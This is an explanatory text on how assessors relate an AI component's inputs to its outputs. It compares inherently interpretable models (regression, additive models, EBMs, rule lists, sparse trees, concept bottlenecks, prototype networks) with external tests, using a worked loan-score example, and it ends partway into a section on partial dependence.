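# Testing how an AI component turns inputs into outputs: interpretable models and external test methods

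## What it means to relate an AI component's inputs to its outputs

An AI component takes an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray image, and returns an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. If the component was produced by machine learning, the numbers inside a model determine the rule that connects the two. No programmer wrote that rule; a training procedure adjusted the numbers until the model's outputs fitted example data. Explaining an output means stating how it depends on the input. An assessor may need such an explanation when an applicant contests a refusal or a developer wants to know why the component got a case wrong.

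An accuracy test compares a component's outputs with known right answers, so it does not show how the component gets from inputs to outputs. A component can score well for reasons that nobody would accept. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had lowered their risk. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when training optimises something different from what they want from the model in use.

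### The component and the application around it

An assessor must first decide which object the explanation is about. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), the assessment catalog of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, defines the model as an architecture together with its learned parameters. It defines the AI component as the model plus the processing steps specific to it, which prepare its inputs and convert its raw outputs. The embedding is the surrounding software that directly affects how the component works, including the interface through which data enter and any module that monitors the component for failures. The component and its embedding, in a given setting, make up the AI application, which can be part of a larger system. In a car with AI-based pedestrian detection, for example, the application includes any module that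 checks the detector's outputs for consistency, but not the software that plans the route, which is part of the car.

The catalog sorts an assessor's work under four headings: data, AI component, embedding and operation. Component and embedding are parts of the application's structure, while data and operation are roughly stages of its life, and the catalog acknowledges that the categories overlap. Methods that relate inputs to outputs mostly fall under the AI component heading, but the other three limit what such methods can establish. The reason a component learned to penalise some feature usually lies in the training data. The embedding can overwrite the component's output, as when a car's monitoring system switches to a fail-safe mode, and then a correct account of the component does not describe what the application did. If the component keeps learning in operation, an explanation of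 its behaviour may become outdated within months.

### A loan score as running example

Take a component that scores loan applications on three yes-or-no features, a feature being one input variable:

f = 0.3 + 0.3·I − 0.2·D + 0.2·I·E

I is 1 if the applicant has a high income, D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and E is 1 if the applicant has long employment; otherwise each is 0. The lender grants a loan at a score of 0.5 or more. All eight combinations are equally common among applicants, which makes the mean score 0.4.

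| High income (I) | High debt (D) | Long employment (E) | Score f | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | granted |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | granted |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | granted |

The case to explain is the applicant with high income (I = 1), high debt (D = 1) and no long employment (E = 0). The score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, exactly the mean, and the lender refuses the loan. An assessor will examine this component first with the formula visible and then with it hidden, when only external tests can show how the score is produced. Because the formula is known in both cases, anyone can check a test's results against it.

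The formula is the model, but the component also includes the pre-processing that turns a salary into a 0 or a 1 and the post-processing that compares the score with 0.5. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification on explainability, points out that a model's features need not be the inputs that a user entered. An explanation in terms of the feature I can therefore describe the model correctly but leave out the salary at which income counts as high, which may be what the applicant wants to know.

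The formula describes the component, not the world. The minus sign before D shows how the component treats debt, but it isn't evidence that debt causes default. Lipton gives a real example from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which chose logistic regression for its credit models partly because it is interpretable. Debt ratio is one of the features, and the score really does depend on it. But borrowers can improve the ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which raises their score without making them any more able to repay.

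### The two routes

An assessor can explain how a model's outputs depend on its inputs in two ways. If the model is *inherently interpretable*, meaning that its own structure can serve as the account of how it reaches an output, the assessor can read the dependence off the model. The assessor can also apply an *external test* to the finished model, for instance by changing inputs and recording what happens to the outputs, and infer the dependence from the results. The literature calls this second approach "post-hoc" because the analysis comes after training.

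Lipton divides the field in the same way but adds that the division is "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques try to establish what a model's parameters do, which is a question about the model's own workings. The routes also do not correspond to two kinds of model, because an assessor can run an external test on a fully readable model. The ISO/IEC definition of a post hoc explanation allows for this.

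Poretschkin and colleagues give a bank's credit scoring as a case where interpretable outputs would help, since staff have to respond when a customer objects to a poor rating. They also note that interpretable models do not suit every problem and that developers often use deep neural networks instead. Anyone with the parameters can follow the arithmetic of such a network from start to finish, but it is unclear what the intermediate numbers mean in human terms. External tests are meant to address this problem.

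### What makes a model readable

Lipton distinguishes three properties that people have in mind when they call a model transparent.

*Simulatability* is a property of the whole model. A model has it if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A decision tree can have a very large number of branches even though any single case passes through only a few, so a person may be able to trace one prediction in a tree that is too big to survey. Lipton suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for each prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition leave only a few orders of magnitude to argue over.

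*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features are not decomposable, even if they are small. Lipton warns against taking the meaning of a weight for granted, even when the parts look clear. A linear model may link vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

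*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but when Lipton wrote, they had no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Later authors have applied the term to the trained model instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, uses it for models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. The loan formula is algorithmically transparent in this newer sense, but Lipton's sense doesn't apply to it because nobody trained it.

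*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If the lender renamed the three loan features x₁, x₂ and x₃ and withheld their meaning, a clerk could still work out every score by hand but would not know what any part of the formula meant.

A bigger disagreement is over whether a type of model can be called interpretable at all. Poretschkin and colleagues list types considered interpretable as of July 2021, including linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule learning. Lipton denies that any of these is interpretable by nature, because a linear model with thousands of features or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) likewise does not treat linear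 regression or decision trees as always simulatable. Lipton's position is stronger, and it is supported by the ISO/IEC definition of intrinsic interpretability, under which the decision process must be intelligible and a structure of millions of parameters usually is not. An assessor can use a list of types to decide where to look, but whether a particular tree is readable depends on its size and features.

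### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

A *local* explanation covers one output, such as why this applicant scored 0.4. A *global* explanation covers the component's behaviour over all inputs, such as how it treats employment in general. A local explanation that is true for one applicant may be false for another. For example, long employment raises an applicant's score only if they have a high income.

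*Faithfulness*, which some sources call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents what the component does. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose an applicant without high income, high debt or long employment scores 0.3, and a loan officer attributes the score to short employment. Most people would believe this because lenders like steady jobs. But the same applicant with long employment would also score 0.3, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful. Lipton observes that human decision-makers are in a similar position, because people readily explain their choices although nobody can inspect how their brains work.

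Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an explanation expresses either a *rationale* or a *justification* in a form that people can understand. A rationale is the information on which a decision was made. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what actually affected it. The specification also accepts that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension, and what the user can control, over faithfulness to the inner workings. That may be sensible for an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but it can mislead an assessor, because a document headed "explanation" may contain only a justification.

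An explanation can be faithful in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it leads to the same outputs as the component. The fidelity criterion of Poretschkin and colleagues and ISO/IEC's behavioural accuracy are both of this kind. In the stronger sense, it also describes the process that produces those outputs. A lookup table of the eight loan scores would agree with the formula on every input but contain none of its arithmetic. The table would still fully answer how the score depends on the features. But with thirty yes-or-no features, it would have over a billion rows, and agreement on the few thousand that had been checked would not establish agreement on the rest.

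The word "test" can refer to two different procedures. An external test produces an explanation, such as a heat map that marks the parts of an image on which a classification depends. A second kind of procedure checks an existing explanation, for example by seeing whether the heat map changes when the model does. Poretschkin and colleagues treat choosing a method and checking it as separate tasks. An assessor who reports that "the component was tested for explainability" could mean either procedure, and running the method does not show whether its result is true.

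### How much access a method needs

Methods differ in what they require from the component's owner. Some need only the outputs for inputs that the assessor submits. These outputs can be more or less detailed. An assessor who sees only "refused", for example, cannot tell a loan score of 0.4 from one of 0.1. Other methods need gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Ordinary software computes gradients from inside the model. The most demanding methods need all the weights, which also give the assessor access to the model's internal states as it produces an output. Some checks also retrain the model, which requires the training data.

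ISO/IEC split the common term "black box" into two. A *closed box* is a system from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* is a system that lacks intrinsic interpretability. The sealed loan formula is a closed box but not an opaque one, because inspecting it would show how it works. A large neural network with published weights is opaque even though anyone can inspect it. The methods an assessor can use therefore depend on access. The first route requires it, because an assessor cannot read even a short decision tree behind a closed interface.

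### The four families of ISO/IEC TS 6254

ISO/IEC group the technical approaches into four families. Matching them to the two routes takes some interpretation, and only two of the families match clearly. *Inherently interpretable components*, with subheadings for legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge, correspond to the first route. *Post hoc methods*, which the specification divides into local and global, correspond to the second.

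*Empirical analysis* includes error analysis, fine-grained evaluation, datasets built for a particular analysis, and ablation, which means removing something and measuring the difference. Most of this is closest to external testing, because it examines how a system behaves when run. It usually produces findings about groups of cases, such as that errors cluster among applicants with high debt. These findings can show where to look, but they don't explain any single score. Ablation can also remove part of the model itself, which requires access to more than its outputs. The specification lists *data explanation* separately from the four families, and it belongs to neither route because it explains the data, not the component.

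*Architecture- and task-driven methods* fall between interpretable models and external tests. The developer changes the component's design or task so that it gives more information with its output. If a component works in several steps and each step passes a readable result to the next, a person can follow the process between steps much as they would follow a decision tree, though not necessarily within each step. These methods also include having a model generate a rationale alongside its decision. This can make the model look interpretable, but the decision may not have depended on what the rationale mentions, so an assessor has to check the rationale like the result of any external test.

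## Models whose structure shows how inputs become outputs

An assessor who can see the loan formula can work out why an applicant was refused. In the running example, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. The first 0.3 goes to every applicant, high income adds another 0.3, high debt takes away 0.2, and the employment term adds nothing. The assessor can also work out that either low debt or long employment would have raised this applicant's score to 0.6, which is enough to get the loan.

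The product 0.2·I·E needs care because it makes long employment add 0.2 to the output for applicants with high income and nothing for the rest. Statisticians call such a term an *interaction*. One interaction is easy to follow, but a model fitted to real data may need dozens. The families of readable models differ largely in how they limit interactions.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, has no interactions unless the developer adds them. It gives each feature one coefficient and adds up the products:

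log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of the outcome. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the *odds*, and its logarithm is the *log-odds*. Training searches for the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small or sets some to zero.

A coefficient is the change in the log-odds when its feature goes up by one unit, with every other feature held fixed. If high debt has a coefficient of −0.69, it halves the odds of repayment, since e^−0.69 is about 0.5, but it doesn't halve the probability. An applicant who would otherwise have a 50% chance of repaying drops to 33%, one at 90% drops to 82%, and one at 10% drops to about 5%. A reader therefore needs an applicant's other features to calculate the effect of high debt on that applicant's probability, even though the model contains no interactions.

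The size of a coefficient can't show how important a feature is unless the features share a scale. Measuring income in thousands of euros instead of euros makes its coefficient a thousand times larger but leaves the model's outputs unchanged (ignoring the penalty). Each feature also has a single coefficient, so an extra €1,000 of income changes the log-odds by the same amount at €20,000 as at €200,000, whether or not the data support that.

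### Additive models and Explainable Boosting Machines

A *generalized additive model* replaces each straight line with a curve:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, y is a probability and g converts it to log-odds; for a numerical outcome, g can leave y unchanged. A reader finds the applicant's value on each curve and adds the heights. Many versions also include terms that combine two features, which a reader can view as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through the sum for one passenger on the *Titanic*, using a model with three such two-feature terms. The constant is −0.010 and the terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, for a total of about −1.92, almost all of it from the second term. Log-odds of −1.92 correspond to a 13% chance of survival.

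The *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM) is an additive model trained by boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. In ordinary boosting, a tree can split on several features and so capture interactions between them. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains that EBM training limits each tree to one feature. The procedure first divides each feature's range into bins. It then fits a shallow tree to the first feature, multiplies the tree's predictions by a low learning rate, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, working on the error that remains, and repeats the whole cycle many times.

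All the trees for one feature add up to a single curve, which software can store as a table with one number per bin. The final curves are averages over several models fitted to different subsamples of the data, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). The procedure adds pairs of features only after it has fitted a model with single-feature curves. The curves are step functions because the procedure uses bins and trees, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out. Two applicants whose incomes differ by one euro can therefore fall on different steps. A reader who sees a jump at €41,300 should check how many training cases lie near it before looking for a real-world explanation.

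The loan scores show what can go wrong without pairs. If the lender fits an additive model with no pair term to the eight scores by least squares, the result is

0.25 + 0.4·I − 0.2·D + 0.1·E

Every score is off by 0.05, but all eight decisions are the same as before. The employment curve now rises by 0.1 for everybody, including applicants with low income, whose scores under the original formula did not depend on employment. The curve describes the new model accurately but misrepresents the pattern in the data, and checking only the decisions would not reveal the difference.

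Adding the pair term brings back the exact scores but creates another problem, because the same function can be divided between single-feature curves and pair terms in more than one way. The original formula is one division. This is another:

0.25 + 0.4·I − 0.2·D + 0.1·E + 0.2·(I − ½)(E − ½)

It gives the same score for every applicant. EBM software chooses between equivalent formulas through a step called purification, which moves as much of the effect as possible into the single-feature curves and leaves only the remainder in the pair term. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes the resulting curves as holding the full and sole effect of each feature. For the loan scores, purification produces the second formula. Its employment curve rises by 0.1, as in the model without pairs. But for an applicant with low income, the pair term falls by 0.1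 when employment goes from short to long, so the two changes cancel. Anyone who reads only the employment curve and not the contour map will wrongly conclude that longer employment helps low earners. What counts as a feature's "sole effect" depends on the convention used to divide the function between curves and pair terms, so a reader has to know that convention to interpret the curves.

Building such a model also requires choosing which pairs of features to include. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and with larger groups the number of possible terms grows exponentially, as Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) note in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*. The standard selection method for EBMs, FAST, is a quick greedy search. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how stable its choices are in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling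 Foundation Models*. They used each selection method to pick eight interactions from 500 samples, then repeated the selection with 100, 200, 300 and 400 samples and counted how many of the eight stayed the same. With FAST, between 55% and 60% did, compared with between 60% and 88% for their own method, which extracts interactions from a large pretrained network.

These percentages are easier to judge against the overlap expected by chance. The datasets in the study had fewer than ten features. Nine features form 36 pairs, so two random choices of eight pairs would share 22% on average. Six features form only 15 pairs, so random choices would share more than half. FAST's 55% overlap with itself may therefore be less impressive than it sounds. The reference set is also the same method's choice from more data, so a high overlap would show that the method is consistent, not that it chose the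 right pairs. Even if such a model has no pair term for income and employment, the two may interact in the data.

Koike's more basic complaint is that the curves and contour maps of EBMs are often too irregular to compare with what is known about the subject. Leaving out the two-feature terms would make the model simpler, but it can greatly increase the error. On bicycle rental data, Koike's EBM had twice the error without them. Koike instead restricts each two-feature term to a single smooth hill or valley, which is easy to describe. However, training depends on the random starting point, and Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one with the lowest training error. Other runs may have produced different hills or valleys that fit nearly as well.

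### Rule lists and optimal sparse trees

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that apply in order, and the first rule that matches decides the case. The loan decisions fit into a list of four lines:

1. If income is not high, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt is not high, grant.
3. Otherwise, if employment is long, grant.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The applicant in the running example matches none of the first three rules and is refused under the fourth. A simple training procedure finds a rule that covers many cases with few mistakes, removes those cases from the data, and repeats this on the rest. Other procedures search over whole lists and add a penalty for each rule. The most common misreading is to quote one rule without the ones before it. For example, rule 3 applies only to applicants with high income and high debt, but quoted alone it appears to grant a loan to anyone with long employment.

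A *decision tree* asks one question at each branching point, and the path that a case follows ends in a leaf, which holds the output. The usual training procedure is greedy: it picks the question that best separates the outcomes, splits the data, and repeats the process in each part. It never goes back to revise an early question, so it can end up with a larger or less accurate tree than necessary. *Optimal sparse* methods instead look for the tree with the lowest value of

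(share of cases the tree gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is a penalty that the developer sets. Suppose the lender wants to replace the formula with a tree that reproduces the eight loan decisions. The best trees of each size cost as follows.

| Tree | Decisions wrong | Cost at λ = 0.05 | Cost at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 leaf: refuse everyone | 3 of 8 | 0.425 | 0.475 |
| 2 leaves: grant if income is high | 1 of 8 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
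| 3 leaves | 1 of 8 | 0.275 | 0.425 |
| 4 leaves: the rule list drawn as a tree | 0 of 8 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

At λ = 0.05 the four-leaf tree is the best. At λ = 0.1 the best tree has two leaves, and its one mistake is the applicant in the running example, who now gets the loan. A developer who raises the penalty to make the tree easier to read may therefore also change who is refused. The table also shows how a greedy method can fail. After the split on income, no single further question reduces the number of mistakes, so a procedure that looks one step ahead and counts only mistakes would stop there, even at the lower penalty. Common greedy methods avoid this particular failure by measuring how mixed the outcomes in each leaf are, but they still look only one step ahead.

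The search can prove that a tree is optimal without building every other tree. It keeps the best tree found so far and calculates, for each unfinished tree, a lower bound on the penalized error of any tree that could grow from it. At λ = 0.05, once the search has found the four-leaf tree, with a penalized error of 0.200, it can discard all trees with five or more leaves because their leaf penalties alone total at least 0.25. Smaller trees get at least one of the eight decisions wrong and have a penalized error of at least 0.225, so the four-leaf tree is optimal. In real data, applicants with identical features may have different outcomes. No tree can separate these applicants, so some errors are unavoidable, and counting them also raises the bounds.

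Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, the method tested in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, works on yes-or-no variables, so someone must first turn income into questions such as "above €40,000?", and the tree is proven optimal only for those questions. There may also be more than one optimal tree. For example, a tree that splits on income, then employment, then debt also has four leaves and makes no mistakes. Both trees show exactly how they work and agree on every decision, but they can give an applicant different reasons. If an applicant has high income, low debt and long employment, one tree grants the loan because income is high and debt is low, and the other because income is high and employment is long.

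A feature's position in a tree can also mislead people about its importance. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) cites a study in which people looking for the most important feature in a tree tended to choose the one in the first question. That feature may affect the output less than another that appears in many branches further down.

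### How correlation, size and engineered features spoil a reading

When two features carry nearly the same information, training can shift weight between them with almost no effect on the outputs. Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature, T, which is 1 if the applicant pays the higher tax rate, and T equals I for every applicant in the training data. The formula can then replace its term 0.3·I with 0.15·I + 0.15·T, or with 0.5·I − 0.2·T, without changing any of these applicants' scores. A reader of the last version would correctly report that the formula counts paying the higher tax rate against applicants. The three versions give different scores only to applicants whose income and tax status don't match, and the training data contain none.

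When two features are near-copies, the penalty or training procedure, rather than the data, determines how the model splits the weight between them. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients is smallest when the weight is divided evenly, whereas a penalty on their absolute values is the same for 0.3 and 0 as for 0.15 and 0.15. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* says that the EBM reduces the effects of correlation by rotating through the features. Since the EBM adjusts each feature in turn by small steps, the two near-copies should end up with similar curves, and the split should be more repeatable between training runs. Each curve then shows only about half of the joint effect, so someone who ranks features by the height of their curves will place both too low.

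Correlation between features also makes a model harder to repair. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk shows why readable models appeal to hospitals. In an additive model, a doctor could see the asthma term, recognise the mistake and delete it. But if the developer then retrains the model on data that include inhaler prescriptions, it may give patients with those prescriptions a lower risk instead.

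Some models stay easier to interpret than others as they grow. A person can still trace single cases through a tree that is too big to read in full, and Sokol and Vogt point out that a reader of an additive model can study a few features and ignore the rest, because the terms are simply added. Such a partial reading is accurate for the cases or features it covers, but it can't support a claim about the whole model, such as that no branch uses the applicant's district.

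Pruning does not make a model understandable if its features are obscure. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a linear model with few terms whose inputs are *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network has computed from the original data. Developers create a milder form of the same problem when they combine raw columns to gain accuracy. A ratio of two account balances averaged over six months may be a good predictor, but a loan applicant would struggle to say what the number means.

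### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Images and free text don't come with named features, so additive models and trees are of little use on them directly. A *concept bottleneck model* tries to supply such features. Its first part, usually a neural network, predicts a set of named concepts from the raw input, and its second part computes the output from those concepts alone. If the lender received scanned payslips and letters, a network could predict high income, high debt and long employment from the documents, and the loan formula could turn these predictions into a score. A loan officer who saw that the network had misread a payslip could correct the concept, and the formula would recalculate the score. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring What Matters* that some recent systems have the same design with a language model as the first part. The language model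 answers fixed questions about a case, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

The training data must contain the true value of every concept for every example, which is expensive. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent* training fits the first part to the true concepts and the second part to the true concepts and outputs, so the two meet only when the model is in use.
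- *Sequential* training fits the first part in the same way, but fits the second to the first part's predictions.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising w × (error on concepts) + (error on outputs), where the weight w sets how much the concepts matter. At w = 0 the concepts play no role, and the model is an ordinary neural network with misleading labels.

Most of these models pass each concept on as a number between 0 and 1, which often carries information that the concept's name does not cover. This is called *leakage*. For example, a network might output 0.97 for "high income" when the applicant lives in one district and 0.93 when the applicant lives in another. Both values mean "high income", so a check of the concept's accuracy would not reveal a problem, but the second part of the model can use the difference to treat the districts differently. *If Concept Bottlenecks are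 the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, when the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread elsewhere. Training then rewards the network for encoding any hint of the spread in the biopsy concepts.

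Parisini and colleagues showed that models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how far they rely on their concepts as named. On a small synthetic table, they compared two jointly trained models with the same concept weight. One passed its concepts on as probabilities and the other as log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so leave more room for extra information. The models were 99.3% and 99.5% accurate on the concepts, and 99.0% and 99.1% on the output. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should do no harm if the second part of the model relies on the concepts as named. Compared with a second part trained directly on true concepts, the probability model lost no accuracy and the log-odds model lost 30 percentage points. In a similar pair of models for images of simple shapes, a tenfold cut in the concept weight produced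 a loss of 14 points, although accuracy before the replacement was almost identical.

A loss of accuracy after correction is strong evidence of leakage, but its absence proves little, because a model can leak and still respond well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues therefore propose to measure the extra information itself. For each concept they calculate

max(0, [MI(predicted concept, output) − MI(true concept, output)] / H(output))

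where MI, mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H, entropy, measures how uncertain the output is to begin with. A positive value means that the predicted concept reveals more about the right output than the real concept does. Across eight test settings, two of them with real images, the average of this score correlated with the loss of accuracy after correction at between 0.49 and 0.84. The score is useful for comparing models, but the lower figure, which comes from images of skin lesions, suggests that it can't replace the correction test.

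*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* contains a simpler check. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the output, then takes those with the weakest correlations. It trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's predictions of them. If the second classifier does better, the predictions contain information that the true values don't. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also trains classifiers to estimate leakage, and finds that the choice of classifier affects how stable the measurement is.

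Skirzyński and colleagues tested bottleneck models on sorting pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts, using a rule the researchers knew. They first trained a model on the concepts that the rule used. Its accuracy was 84.5% without corrections and 92.0% when every concept could be corrected, compared with 88% for an ordinary neural network. They then had an image-and-text model label the concepts automatically, as developers often do to save money. The bottleneck model trained on these labels was 71.9% accurate, but correcting its concepts with true values reduced its accuracy to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

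The researchers tested whether the drop in accuracy came from wrong automatic labels, which could have made the true values a poor fit for the rest of the model. They fed the model its own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding changes no answer, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, because the model had been relying on the digits that rounding removes. They saw the same drop after corrections on two real datasets. Their robots are much simpler than a medical image, so the exact percentages should not be expected elsewhere, but the rounding test is easy to repeat on any bottleneck model that passes on probabilities.

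Rounding can also prevent leakage. A "hard" bottleneck passes on only 0 or 1, and Parisini and colleagues regard leakage as impossible by construction if the developer also trains the two parts independently. Rounding doesn't help when concepts are missing. In another of the robot experiments, the concept set lacked some foot shapes, which 40% of the test robots had. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, against 92% of the others. *Concept embedding models* are meant to make up for missing concepts by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of one. They are often more accurate, but Parisini and colleagues argue that the additional accuracy comes mainly from information outside the concepts, so a person who reads the concepts sees less of what decides the output.

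When people can read a model's weights, they are also tempted to edit them. Skirzyński and colleagues tried a plausible constraint that having knees could not count against one of the robot types. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so a routine check would not have caught the problem. But the true rule used knees, and they were also the concept that most often needed correction. With the constraint, correcting every concept improved accuracy by one or two points instead of about eight.

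### Prototype networks and networks with labelled parts

Prototype networks explain an output by showing which known cases the input resembles. Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known design for images in 2019. It uses a neural network to turn each region of a picture into a list of numbers. Training produces prototypes, which are also lists of numbers, and ties each one to a region of a training picture. To classify a new picture, the model finds the region closest to each prototype and scores the similarity. For each class, it multiplies every score by that prototype's weight for the class and adds up the results. A reader can see, for example, that a bird's head matched the head of a particular sparrow in the training set and that the match added 2.1 points to the score for "sparrow".

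The sum is exact and the pictures are real, but a reader cannot see why the two regions count as similar. The network compares them as internal lists of numbers, and nothing in its training guarantees that the closeness of those lists depends on what a person notices in the pictures. Two bird heads may match because of the beak, the lighting or the background. A prototype therefore shares a weakness with a leaking concept, since the label that the reader sees may not match the property that the model uses.

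In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) make the last stage of an ordinary neural network for tabular data readable. After training the network, they train a *sparse autoencoder* on its last hidden layer. This second, small network re-expresses the layer's activity as a larger set of internal features, only some of which are active for any one case. The output is a weighted sum of these features. To name each feature, they collect the training cases that activate it most strongly and search for a short rule that describes those cases. In census data on income, one feature's description was "not married, aged 37 or younger, and below a certain level of education".

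The model is only partly interpretable, although Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable. The weighted sum is exact, but the features' names come from an external test. The rule just quoted covers 61% of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and other rules in the same table cover as few as 24%. Some internal features have no rule and still affect the output, as the researchers acknowledge. The length of the explanation also varies. On average, three features are active per decision in a dataset of spam e-mails, 19 in one on credit and 115 in one on forest types. Nineteen rules with two or three conditions each would be a long explanation for a loan officer to give an applicant.

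### Tabular models with a readable last step

*Tabular foundation models* are large networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes and a new case, the network predicts the new case's outcome without further training. The predictions are accurate, but no one can follow how the network's many layers produce them. Two designs from 2026 keep the large network but use a simple rule to produce the final answer.

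Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) use local linear fits in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. Their method first fits one linear model to a large network's predictions for the whole training table. For each new case, it finds the training rows that the network represents most similarly and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. It then adds the two sets of coefficients, and the combined model produces class scores, which a last step converts to probabilities. A feature's contribution is its combined coefficient times the difference between the new case's value and the training average.

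The loan scores show what this gains and what it hides. Assume that the large network reproduces the scores exactly, and leave out the penalties that the real method uses. The shared linear model is the additive one from before, 0.25 + 0.4·I − 0.2·D + 0.1·E. For the applicant in the running example, suppose the similar rows are those with high income. Among them the shared model's error is −0.05 + 0.1·E, so the combined rule is

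0.20 + 0.4·I − 0.2·D + 0.2·E

which gives 0.4, the correct score. Each feature has an average of 0.5, so income contributes +0.2, debt −0.1 and employment −0.1, on top of a starting value of 0.4. For an applicant with low income, the similar rows would be those with low income, and the coefficient for employment would be 0. The method therefore handles the interaction correctly without containing an interaction term. But neither list of contributions mentions that the weight of employment depends on income, because that dependence sits in the choice of similar rows. Eisenberg and colleagues state the limitation themselves: the contributions do not explain how the features affected which rows were selected, or the coefficients fitted to them.

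In the other design, the prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replace the last layer of a tabular foundation model with a function that weights each training case by its similarity to the new one. In the simplest version, the ten nearest cases get equal weight and all others get none. If four of those ten borrowers repaid their loans, the predicted probability of repayment is 0.4. A loan officer can pull the ten files and judge whether they are fair comparisons.

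Miftachov and colleagues grade such models by how interpretable their weights are. At the lowest interpretable grade, the prediction is a weighted average, but any function can produce the weights. At the next, the same network function represents the new case and the old ones, so a weight can reflect how similar they are. At the highest grade, the weight depends only on the distance between the two representations. They also measure how many cases a reader has to look at, using perplexity, which equals 10 when ten cases share the weight equally and rises as the weight spreads out. If perplexity reaches several thousand, the average is still exact but involves too many cases to inspect in practice. Even at the highest grade, the large network computes the representations being compared, so the loan officer can see which ten applicants counted as similar but not which of their features made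 them so.

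## Tests that vary inputs over a whole dataset

If the lender keeps the loan formula secret, an assessor can still submit applications and read the scores. With three yes-or-no features, eight queries would give the score for every possible application. A real component may have thirty features, many of them numerical, so the assessor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to summarise the results. Assessors usually start with a dataset of real cases, change one feature at a time, and record how the outputs change.

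### Partial dependence and individual curves

*Partial dependence* answers the question of how the average output changes as one feature changes. The assessor sets the feature to some value x in every case, leaves each case's other features alone, and averages the component's outputs:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, other features of case i)

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. In the loan example, the average score is 0.35 when every applicant's employment is set to short and 0.45 when it is set to long. Long employment therefore raises the average score by 0.1, although no individual applicant's score rises by that amount.

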